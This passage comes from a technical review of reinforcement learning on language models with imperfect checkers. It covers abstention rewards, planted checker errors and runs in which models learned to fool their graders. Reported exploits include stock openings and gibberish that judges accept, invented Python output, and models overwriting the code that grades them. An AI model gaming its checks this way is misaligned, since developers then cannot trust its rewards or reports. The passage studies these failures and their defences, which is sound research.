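The two-way reward eliminated abstention and raised the number of correct answers, but it raised the number of wrong ones even more. The three-way reward produced two-thirds fewer wrong answers than the two-way reward, but accuracy was 5.7 points lower. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy dropped more, from 28.6% to 18.6%, while wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 12.9%.

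GRPO can find the threshold without estimating the model's confidence, because each group is a small sample of how often the model gets the problem right. Suppose a group contains some abstentions, c correct answers and w wrong ones. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive exactly when the group's mean reward is negative. This happens when c is smaller than k × w, or equivalently when the share of correct answers among those given is below k / (1 + k). Wei and colleagues saw the expected pattern during training, with abstention rising in groups with no correct answer and falling in groups with at least one.

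They rank the models by accuracy minus the share of wrong answers. The three-way reward does clearly best on this score, but the score assigns answers the same three values as the reward does. A user for whom wrong answers do little harm, for example because they are easy to check, might reasonably prefer the model that got 36.7% right.

### When a model stops answering

Rewarding abstention carries the opposite risk, especially in maths, where the model may give up on problems that it would have learned to solve with practice. In a group of 16 with one abstention and 15 wrong answers, the abstention gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as a lone correct answer would get among 15 wrong ones. On a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, about 44% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer, and in those groups GRPO favours abstaining over trying.

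Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, measured where this risk begins. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the school word problems of GSM8K with a reward of 1 for a correct number, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong or unreadable answer. Before training, 70.1% of the answers the model gave were correct, so the break-even penalty from the threshold formula is 0.701 / 0.299, or 2.34. They trained models for 100 steps with penalties above and below this value, then tested them on 500 held-out problems. Before training, the model abstained on 2% of these problems.

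| Penalty | Confidence needed | Runs | Abstained after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.59 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 2 | 99% or more in both |

The highest penalty destroyed the model's usefulness. It refused even the problems that it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

At a penalty of 2.93, a model that is right 70% of the time should also do better by abstaining, but the model in this run kept answering. Its accuracy on the training problems it answered passed 75% within 40 steps, after which answering earned more reward on average than abstaining. Most of this gain seems to have come from real improvement rather than from skipping hard problems, because accuracy also rose to 79% within 40 to 60 steps in the runs with the lowest penalty, where the model hardly skipped any. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this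 as a race between the model getting better and its attempts dying out. At the highest penalty, accuracy reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other, well short of the 90% needed, and the model stopped answering in the training samples between steps 40 and 80. Once all eight responses in a group abstain, they earn the same reward, so the group can't teach the model to start answering again.

The formula predicted the behaviour of whole runs much better than behaviour on single problems. With low penalties, the model still answered most of the problems where its success rate was below the threshold. At a penalty of 2.93 it was somewhat selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times out of eight before training, and on 1% of the others. An update that makes "I don't know" more likely on one problem probably makes it more likely on others too. Bottman and Oblomkov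 measured this effect on logic puzzles, where an update on one kind of puzzle initially changed the model's verdict on the other kind almost as much.

The break-even value of 2.34 applies to their version of GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They note that dividing shifts the threshold, and that the size of the shift depends on the group size and on how much success rates vary between problems. A developer using standard GRPO would need to leave some margin. The experiment is also small, with only one run at each of the two penalties closest to the threshold.

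Because of this race, a developer could start with a mild penalty and raise it once the model's accuracy exceeds the new threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this idea only on the logic puzzles, where the model could either make a claim that always earned some reward, even when false, or give a refutation that a program checked. They set the rewards so that an untrained model would earn slightly more by making the claim. When they trained with these rewards from the start, the share of cases in which the model correctly chose to refute fell to between 4% and 15% in three runs. When they first rewarded only valid, checked work and then switched to the same rewards, that share never fell below 67% in three runs.

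Another approach is to reward abstention only where it is certainly right. Bottman and Oblomkov cite experiments by Song and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to refuse maths problems that have no answer. Adding such problems to the training data, and rewarding refusal only on those, restored the refusals. This rule avoids the collapse because it doesn't reward the model for refusing a problem it could learn to solve. However, guessing still increases the expected reward on every problem that has an answer.

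## Experiments with deliberately faulty checkers

A real checker's mistakes are hard to study during training, because finding them takes a better checker. Researchers can instead choose tasks that a program checks reliably and add mistakes to the rewards on purpose. They then know the true reward throughout, and can compare each model with one trained on clean rewards. Rad and colleagues tested their theory this way on programming problems. Similar experiments on maths have given results that seem to conflict. Wrong rewards on 40% of its problems hardly harmed one model, while another lost nearly all its ability because the checker accepted any response containing a certain word.

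### Rewards flipped at random

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems. They reversed the reward for every response to a randomly chosen share of the problems, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones 0. With clean rewards, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH test, rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With 40% of problems reversed, it reached 72.02%. With 50% reversed, correct and wrong answers are equally likely to be rewarded (J is zero), and training failed, as theory predicts.

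Peak scores may slightly overstate how well the noisy runs did. On the other two tests, a run with 20% of problems reversed peaked above the clean run, which Lv and colleagues attribute to fluctuation.

Llama-3.1-8B did far worse. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 0 when the checker's verdicts were reversed on 30% of problems, although J was still 0.4 and theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues think the difference depends on how well a model reasons before reinforcement learning. A strong model's wrong answers often come with mostly sound working, so rewarding them does limited harm. Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model than Llama-3.1-8B, also still learned with 40% reversed, though more slowly.

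In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) flipped each response's reward independently and found larger losses. Lv and colleagues had avoided this method because they expected it would only slow learning. The table gives GSM8K accuracy after ten passes through the training problems, with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
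| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1% | 60.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4% | 59.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4% | 35.0% |

On the harder MATH problems, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 52.2% to 24.9% at error rates of 0.3 and 0.4, while Llama-3.2-3B's barely changed, from 52.8% to 52.6%. The two models had reached similar accuracy with clean rewards, and this time Llama was the more robust, so reasoning ability alone can't explain robustness to checker errors.

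The training set-ups also differed. El Mansouri and colleagues used a KL penalty, and Lv and colleagues did not. With such a penalty, random errors should in theory lower final accuracy as well as slow learning. El Mansouri and colleagues also removed GRPO's clipping. In a short test on Llama-3.2-1B, restoring the usual clipping raised accuracy under noise by about six points. That test had no run with clean rewards, so part of the gain may be unrelated to noise.

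Flipping single responses also does damage that flipping whole problems avoids. Five wrong responses to a problem should produce no update under GRPO. If the checker accepts each one with a probability of 30%, about five in six such groups get a mixture of verdicts, and training reinforces whichever wrong responses happened to pass. Reversing the whole group gives all five the same reward, so the model learns nothing from it. (Lv and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization, which doesn't compare responses within a group, so this reasoning applies less directly to their runs.)

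Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found a similar difference in programming experiments that Gupta and Joshi summarise. Flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

### Errors that follow a rule

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, researchers at ETH Zurich gave a checker systematic errors as well as random ones. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = 79.637. A program can generate any number of such problems and compute the exact answers.

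The team trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with four responses to each of 64 new problems per step. It set the difficulty so that both models solved roughly 20% of problems at first and about 90% after training with a correct checker. It then added one error at a time:

- **Random errors:** the checker accepted 20% or 50% of wrong responses, or rejected 20% or 50% of correct ones.
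- **Format:** the checker rejected correct responses that contained `\[`, the LaTeX command that opens a displayed formula. In another run, it rejected those that lacked it.
- **Tolerance:** the checker accepted wrong answers that differed from the right one by less than 10%, or by less than 100%.
- **Keyword:** the checker accepted any response containing a chosen word, either "Certainly" or "python".

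The team distinguished four outcomes. In an ideal run, the true reward rises as it does with a correct checker. In a delayed run, it lags behind but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, it rises and then stalls at a lower level, and in a collapse it eventually falls. The table shows how often the trained models solved new problems in one attempt:

| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
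| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong responses at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct responses at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct responses with `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
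| Accepts "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Some random errors seem to do more than delay learning. With a checker that rejected half of its correct responses, OLMo3-7B was still 13.5 points behind the clean run.

Systematic false negatives did little harm because the models found another way to write a correct answer. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so almost nothing earned a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo padded its responses with repeated English words, which fooled the language detector. Both then started improving at arithmetic. Writing answers differently does not help if the checker rejects everything in one area of maths.

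The two keywords had very different effects because the models did more than insert the rewarded word. When the checker rewarded "Certainly", they opened with the word and then usually did the sum properly. Once nearly every response contained it, the rewards no longer separated correct sums from wrong ones, and progress stalled. When the checker rewarded "python", they wrote Python-like code followed by an invented output. One response to the example above gave −33.054 as the result.

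The tolerance errors led to a similar stall. By about step 50, almost every response earned the reward, which left the model little to learn from. The effect was worse for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. Its accuracy stalled at the tightest tolerance, one part in ten thousand, and collapsed at all the others.

ModelScope's checker and the cascade Xin audited both use this tolerance. It works poorly for decimal sums, since it would accept 79.636 when the answer is 79.637. Most maths datasets have fewer such answers, but the result is a good reason to compare decimals exactly when a problem calls for an exact answer.

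### Predicting which errors cause collapse

To explain why one keyword stalled training and another destroyed it, the ETH Zurich team defined the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = (1 / |S_t|) × Σ A*(y), summed over the responses y in S_t

S_t is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and A*(y) is the advantage response y would get from a perfect checker. The conditional advantage is the mean of A*(y) over S_t. It is positive if responses with the trigger tend to be better than others to the same problem, and negative if they tend to be worse. Suppose two of four responses are correct, so that a perfect checker gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the trigger appears in both wrong responses and one correct one, its conditional advantage is (1 − 1 − 1) / 3 = −0.33.

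The team then looked for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo3-7B's responses before training. It used about 60 of them as triggers, with a separate training run for each. These four show the pattern:

| Phrase the checker accepted | Responses containing it before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
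| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. The prompt itself asked the model to "reason step by step", and the model ended up copying the prompt without answering. A common phrase with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, because the model used it wherever it fitted and still did the sums correctly.

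Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage became rarer and did no lasting damage. Those with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct working, so training stalled there too. This agrees with the condition Moya and colleagues derived, that accepted errors sharing little with correct responses spread only if they are common enough at the start.

Other variations support the idea that, to exploit an error, a model has to find the trigger and benefit from it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it. When the checker accepted "python" only half the time, the base models didn't exploit it and learned almost as well as with a correct checker. At 80%, training was much slower but did not collapse completely.

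Conditional advantage is harder to use on a real checker because it requires the true reward. A developer could estimate it by auditing a sample of the untrained model's responses, but would first have to guess which feature triggers the error. The phrases also covered a narrow range of starting frequencies, so the experiment provides little evidence about triggers that a model rarely writes.

### A smaller tolerance that did more harm

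The ETH Zurich team also tested a checker that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct value. If the answer is 100, a symmetric tolerance of 10% accepts anything from 90 to 110, while the one-sided version accepts only 100 to 110. The one-sided checker accepts about half as many wrong answers at the start, so its J is higher and it ought to be the better checker.

The one-sided rule produced worse models than the symmetric rule, especially with OLMo3-7B. The symmetric rule accepts small errors in either direction, so aiming for the exact answer is the safest way to earn the reward. Under the one-sided rule, if the correct answer is 100, a model that aims for 100 gets no reward when it falls slightly short, while one that aims for 105 can miss slightly in either direction and still earn it. The reward therefore pushes the model's answers above the correct value.

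### Wrong answers in the dataset

Zhu and Kang also looked at what happened during training when they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only wrong reference answers, taken from the model's own mistakes.

The model earned an average reward 149% higher with the wrong references than with the correct ones. Its word choice also became less varied, with entropy 9% lower on average. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which the reward strengthens the model's existing errors and discourages exploration. On AIME problems, its responses shrank from an average of 1,343 tokens to 932.

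Training slightly improved the model's accuracy with one attempt per problem, but with several attempts the share of problems it solved fell by up to 6.1 points, so training had reduced the range of problems it could solve. Using random integers as reference answers did even more harm, lowering accuracy by 6.7 to 27.8 points.

Zhu and Kang then tested human errors instead of artificial ones, using a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They corrected 372 of the 600 examples by hand and trained five models on each version. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original version. Errors on 62% of examples would be exceptional in a maths dataset, but the result shows that faulty references can lower scores even when they aren't chosen to match the model's mistakes.

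### Correcting for known error rates

If a checker's error rates are known, a formula can undo their average effect. With a as the false positive rate and b as the false negative rate, the corrected reward is

r̂ = (r̃ − a) / (1 − a − b)

where r̃ is the checker's verdict, 1 or 0. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, an accepted response gets 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. A correct response passes 80% of the time and so averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A wrong one averages 0.

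Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this the backward correction. It needs both error rates, and it becomes unstable as J approaches zero because the formula divides by J. Their alternative, the forward correction, needs only b. It multiplies the update for an accepted response by b and the update for a rejected one by b − 1. On average, correct responses then get a weight of 0 and wrong ones −J, so training pushes the model away from wrong responses and therefore towards correct ones.

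To estimate b during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected responses. Suppose a checker accepts 100 responses, and the language model overturns 2 verdicts in a 10% sample of the rejections. The checker then rejected about 20 correct responses, so b is about 20/120, or 0.17.

GRPO's normalisation would cancel both corrections, so they have to bypass it. El Mansouri and colleagues replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without checker errors.

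The corrections helped when checkers made the kind of errors they assume. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when Cai and colleagues' checker rejected correct answers in certain formats. With real checkers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B with AceMath-7B-RM, the reward model that rejects many correct answers, and their correction raised GSM8K accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. They had to set aside a fifth of the training problems to measure the error rates.

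These gains may not come from removing errors. The forward weight equals the checker's verdict minus the constant 1 − b, so the method changes the baseline and the size of the updates without identifying individual mistakes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* describes the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. In the version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean, the backward correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty.

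This would explain an odd result from El Mansouri and colleagues. Llama-3.2-1B scored 71.0% with corrected rewards at error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, but 65.7% with clean rewards. The researchers suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, but larger rewards might have helped the clean run just as much.

Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction with half the reference answers wrong and found it no more accurate than ordinary GRPO, even when they gave it the true error rates. Four other improved training methods, including the one from *DAPO*, did no better, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean data. A single error rate for the whole dataset can't help because the formula treats problems with wrong references the same as the rest.

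Neither Cai and colleagues nor El Mansouri and colleagues tested their corrections on errors that a model can learn to trigger. As a model learns to trigger such errors, the false positive rate rises, so an estimate made at the start of training soon goes out of date.

### Using a perfect checker some of the time

A perfect checker may be too slow or expensive to run at every step but practical to run occasionally. The ETH Zurich team alternated between its faulty checkers and a perfect one. When the perfect checker ran once every 10 steps, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. With the "python" error, training still collapsed, though slightly later, and preventing the collapse took a perfect check every second step.

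Even then, the models mostly kept writing the trigger, but they learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so only the steps with the perfect checker updated the models. A developer who followed this recipe would get an accurate model that usually writes the trigger, and would waste many training steps.

### The kind of error and its rate

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than how often they occur. Random errors mostly slow learning, although they also lower final accuracy when training is short or uses a KL penalty. Errors the model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first. On this view, the findings of Lv and colleagues don't contradict those of Zhu and Kang, because random flips and the model's own mistakes are different kinds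 of error.

The experiments above mostly support this, but the error rate still matters within each kind of error. GSM8K accuracy fell steadily as El Mansouri and colleagues flipped more rewards, and accuracy also fell steadily as Zhu and Kang raised the share of wrong references. The boundary between kinds is also less clear than the survey suggests. Gupta and Joshi place wrong references among the errors a model cannot exploit, yet Zhu and Kang's model earned far more reward from them than from correct ones. Perhaps the model exploited the wrong references one problem at a time, without a single trick that worked on every problem.

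The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters. The ETH Zurich team found the same delays, plateaus and collapse when it repeated its main experiment on OLMo3-32B, but it trained that model for only 250 steps. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers measure both error rates on the model's own responses at the start and end of training, and report the true reward alongside the training reward.

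## Training runs that learned to fool their checker

Planted errors show how a flaw spreads, but the flaws that matter in practice are usually unknown beforehand. In most of the runs below, researchers trained a model against a checker they expected to work and found its weakness only when the model began to exploit it. The checker was usually another neural network.

### A more accurate checker that worked less well

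In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, an updated version of their study of checker recall, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B four times on the same maths problems with GRPO. One run used Math-Verify alone. In the other three, a small language model rechecked every response that Math-Verify rejected.

| What judged the responses | Average on six benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
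| Before training | 41.0% |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0% |
| Plus an off-the-shelf model | 57.3% |
| Plus a checker trained by another team | 57.0% |
| Plus the team's own fine-tuned checker | 55.6% |

The team made its own checker by training the off-the-shelf model further on about 20,000 of that model's verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. This raised its precision and recall on a fixed test set. The run looked normal for about 450 iterations, and then the reward jumped. At each checkpoint, the team also had GPT-4o judge responses to 1,000 training problems. Accuracy by GPT-4o's verdicts did not rise with the reward, and it later fell steeply. The model solving the problems had started answering with single symbols or long stretches of gibberish, and the checker accepted them. The 55.6% comes from the run's best checkpoint, so it does not reflect the collapse.

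The same checker failed again on two other datasets. On a harder set of maths problems, training with it gave an average score of 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for Math-Verify alone. On general science questions, the checker's rewards diverged from GPT-4o's after about 200 steps. After training, the model scored 35.9% on a subset of GPQA, down slightly from 36.4% before.

The fine-tuning examples all came from real attempts at problems, so the checker may never have learned how to handle a response that wasn't one. The off-the-shelf checker also accepted many of the worthless answers in the team's tests, but the model in training never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model, with 7 billion parameters, wasn't strong enough to discover the weakness. If so, a small model's failure to exploit a checker is weak evidence of how that checker would hold up against a larger one.

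As a defence, they tried an xVerify checker with 3 billion parameters. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and the model trained with it reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.4% for the best of the four runs above. They argue that when a checker writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which xVerify does not do, a response has more text to influence. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one training run of about 550 steps.

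### Runs that ended in a stock phrase

A response can fool a checker without containing any answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged each response by comparing it with a reference answer. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When given 5,000 new questions, the trained model responded to 94.26% of them with only the same two-word heading, of the kind that normally introduces reasoning. Nearly all the other responses were similar openings. The judge marked about 90% of these openings correct.

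At that acceptance rate, a model that can solve fewer than nine in ten of the questions earns more reward by stopping at the heading than by trying to answer. The model also didn't have to invent the heading, since language models often begin with such phrases. Under similar conditions, the ETH Zurich team's phrase experiments ended in collapse. The run's KL penalty was too weak to prevent the drift.

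Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges on ten empty responses, including punctuation marks and stock openings. Averaged over five sets of questions, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters accepted 80.6% of them, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted only 12.6%, so a larger judge isn't necessarily safer. GPT-4o's result also matters for the previous experiment, where GPT-4o supplied the true reward. It evidently rejected the symbols and gibberish there, because its judgements differed from the checker's, but it may have missed other tricks.

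The researchers suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the response. Removing the question from the judge's prompt cut the large Qwen judge's acceptance of empty responses from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, which supports this explanation. Leaving out the question is an easy precaution for maths, although a judge sometimes needs it. Asking judges to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts was unreliable. It raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's acceptance rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

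Their main defence was a retrained checker. They cut 20,000 responses down to their first sentences, labelled these fragments wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter checker accepted 0.1% of the empty responses and still agreed closely with human judgements on real ones. But the team never repeated the training run with the new checker. The test phrases didn't appear in its training examples, but most were the same kind of text, and a model in training might find a different kind that fools it.

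Gupta and Joshi describe another study that did test a hardened judge during training. On MATH problems, ten runs against a yes/no judge differed only in their random seed, and five collapsed, mostly into empty responses that became fixed within about 170 steps. A single clean run, like the one with xVerify, is therefore weak evidence of safety. The researchers then fine-tuned the judge on short texts that had fooled it. The average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the hardened judge prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. A fresh search still found texts that the hardened judge accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested any defence against exploitable errors during training.

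### Step scores as the reward

Every simple way of combining a process reward model's step scores into one reward favours some response that nobody wants. Suppose a process reward model gives 0.9 to each sound step, 0.95 to an empty remark such as a restatement of the question, and 0.99 to a lone sentence that makes no mathematical claim:

| Response | Sum | Average | Product | Lowest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
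| Five sound steps | 4.50 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| The same steps plus five empty ones | 9.25 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| One sentence with no mathematics | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Adding up the step scores rewards padding, because every extra step earns more points. Multiplying them penalises extra steps, and so does taking the lowest score if an added step is at all doubtful. Under both methods, the safest response has no real content. Averaging can favour either padding or saying nothing.

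Tests on fixed solutions suggest that padding can fool some process reward models. *EST-PRM* (2026) altered 4,687 solutions without changing their correctness and scored them with five public models. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and DeepSeek-PRM reacted most to inflated step counts. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) also warns that step-level rewards let models earn credit with wordy but empty steps.

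Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems with GRPO, using process reward models as the only reward. When the reward was the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, it reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model answered every problem with the same sentence, an introduction to a step-by-step solution that it never gave.

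This process reward model had looked robust beforehand. The researchers had searched for text that would raise its score when inserted before a flawed solution, and the search failed. The same method raised the score of a smaller model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, from 0.24 to 0.95. But the search had to leave the flawed solution in place, whereas a model in training could drop it.

With the Skywork model as the reward, the trained model kept writing long solutions. The reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never passed 4%. To see how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's responses to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the untrained model's responses and 0.641 for the trained model's, which fell to 0.472 after rewording. So 43% of the gain depended on phrasing. The other 57%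 doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, since almost all the answers were still wrong.

The low accuracy by itself proves less than it seems to. AIME problems are far too hard for a model this small, and in *VeriGate* the same model scored zero on AIME 2024 even after training with a correctness reward. *VeriGate* offers a fairer comparison, because it used easier problems and changed only the reward. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH, once with Math-Verify as the reward and once with the product of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's step scores:

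| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Math-Verify | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| Product of step scores | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| Math-Verify, with the product only when all responses fail | 71.0% | 39.6% |
| The full *VeriGate* method | 72.1% | 41.6% |

These are final scores from separate runs. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 92.0% on GSM8K with step scores, almost as high as the 92.3% it scored with Math-Verify. Size may not explain the difference between the models, because the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters in the larger model but all the parameters of the smaller one.

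The wrong responses that fooled the process reward model had more words and steps than other wrong responses, and they repeated certain stylistic words. Multiplying step scores ought to favour short responses, so the model must have scored orderly, detailed writing highly enough to outweigh that effect. A developer can't predict this exploit from the formula alone.

Scoring the responses with a second process reward model, Math-Shepherd, exposed the exploitation. On hard problems, responses from the model trained on step scores averaged 0.51 from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM but 0.03 from Math-Shepherd. For the full *VeriGate* method, the averages were 0.20 and 0.14. This comparison needs no reference answers, but two process reward models with similar training data might make the same mistakes.

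*VeriGate* defends against this with a gate that uses the process reward model's step scores only when Math-Verify rejects all eight responses in a group, since GRPO would otherwise learn nothing from that group. When Math-Verify accepts some responses and rejects others, its verdicts set the reward. The third row of the table shows that the gate alone undoes the damage. But before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH problems, so the step scores initially set the reward for a large share of the training. In those groups, nothing stops the model from exploiting the scores.

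The full method also changes how those groups use the scores. It credits each token with the sum of the step scores from that point to the end, then compares this sum with the group's average. *VeriGate* proves that shifting or rescaling all the scores in a group by the same amount has no effect, but the proof doesn't cover padding a single response. Suppose two responses score 0.6 on every step, and one has five steps and the other ten. The opening step gets 3.0 in the short response and 6.0 in the long one, against a group average of 2.8, so the update favours the start of the longer response. This effect may be small in practice, because *VeriGate* found far fewer wrong responses with high step scores with its method than with the product reward.

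Step scores can still help where a correctness reward gives no signal. After training on 2,969 MATH problems that it had failed in every attempt, the small model scored 36.4% on MATH-500 when the product of step scores was the only reward, compared with 20.0% when the reward was correctness.

Another defence is to improve the process reward model. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train a generator to write errors that get past the process reward model while that model learns to catch them. With this training, the models that solve the problems were 3.4 points more accurate on average than with the strongest alternative. This gain doesn't show how well the improved reward model would work as the sole reward, the setting in which the others failed.

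### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

Models can exploit written rules too, if the rules test only a consequence of what the developer wants. Gupta and Joshi summarise an experiment by Helff and colleagues (2026) on logic puzzles, in which a model sees labelled examples and must find the rule behind the labels. The checker tested whether the model's proposal reproduced the labels.

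Suppose trains 1 and 4 go east because each has a red carriage. "Trains with a red carriage go east" and "trains 1 and 4 go east" both reproduce the labels, but only the first is a rule. Models trained with rewards that checked only the labels learned to list individual trains instead of stating a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. The training reward and the true reward began to diverge at about step 250, and by step 500 the gap was 3.5 on a ten-point scale. Models used this shortcut more as training went on and as they put more effort into reasoning.

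Testing the proposal on an isomorphic puzzle, which has the same structure but different names, exposes the shortcut. If the trains are renumbered, the rule about red carriages still works but the list fails. When the researchers used this stricter check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. The remedy works only for this kind of shortcut, and only on tasks that a program can rewrite without changing their structure. A maths checker could change the numbers in a problem, but it would then need the new correct answer, and the response would have to contain a method that a program can run.

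### Habits copied from training data

Many developers train a model on another model's responses, a practice called distillation, before starting reinforcement learning. If some of those responses exploit the checker, the model may start reinforcement learning with the habit. Khalifa and colleagues (2026) studied this with Countdown-Code, an environment in which a model can overwrite the code that grades it. According to Gupta and Joshi, two of eight models learned to overwrite it through reinforcement learning alone, and their true reward stalled. The researchers then distilled six models on responses of which only 1.2% contained hacking. Two, both from the Qwen family, began hacking within 100 steps, and their true reward collapsed. Hacking peaked at 80% to 90% of responses. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, hacked little or not at all.

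Two in six isn't clearly more than two in eight, so the evidence that distillation makes hacking more common is weak. The change from a stall to a collapse is more striking, but it too rests on a few models. Keeping only the distillation examples that earned the true reward removed the inherited hacking. But a developer who filters the examples with the same checker used later as the reward would keep the ones that fool it. The judge's mistakes in preparing DeepSeek-R1's supervised data therefore seem more serious than they did on their own, since later reinforcement learning could amplify a rare bad example.

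Gupta and Joshi also describe a defence for a model that can already overwrite its grader on programming tasks. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, overwrote its grader in 99.9% of responses and solved 1.2% of the problems. Researchers found a pattern in its internal activations that tracked the hacking and reduced the advantage of responses that showed it. The model then solved 12.0% of the problems but still hacked the grader in 24.9% of responses. The method also needs access to the model's internals.

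### Lenient and strict errors

Most of these failures came from checkers that accepted too much. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compared lenient checkers with strict ones on a non-maths task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. They built in the flaws on purpose, but copied shortcuts that developers take. The model explains why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request with ten features, and a program works out which features decide the outcome. The true reward is high when an explanation names the deciding features and few others.

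One lenient checker tested only whether the named features were sufficient to determine the decision. It did not penalise irrelevant features, so a 4-billion-parameter model learned to name about eight when three were enough. The checker's score reached 0.94 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Two runs trained on the exact reward, which does penalise irrelevant features, ended at 0.838 and 0.905.

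A checker that was missing one of the access rules scored explanations too low, but the models trained on it ended at 0.875 and 0.840, about as good as with the exact reward. It still usually ranked better explanations above worse ones, and group-relative training depends mainly on the ranking. A checker that randomly misread 15% of the features also scored too low on average, but the models trained on it ended at only 0.678 and 0.648.

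Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula to 13 runs:

damage ≈ β × s × u

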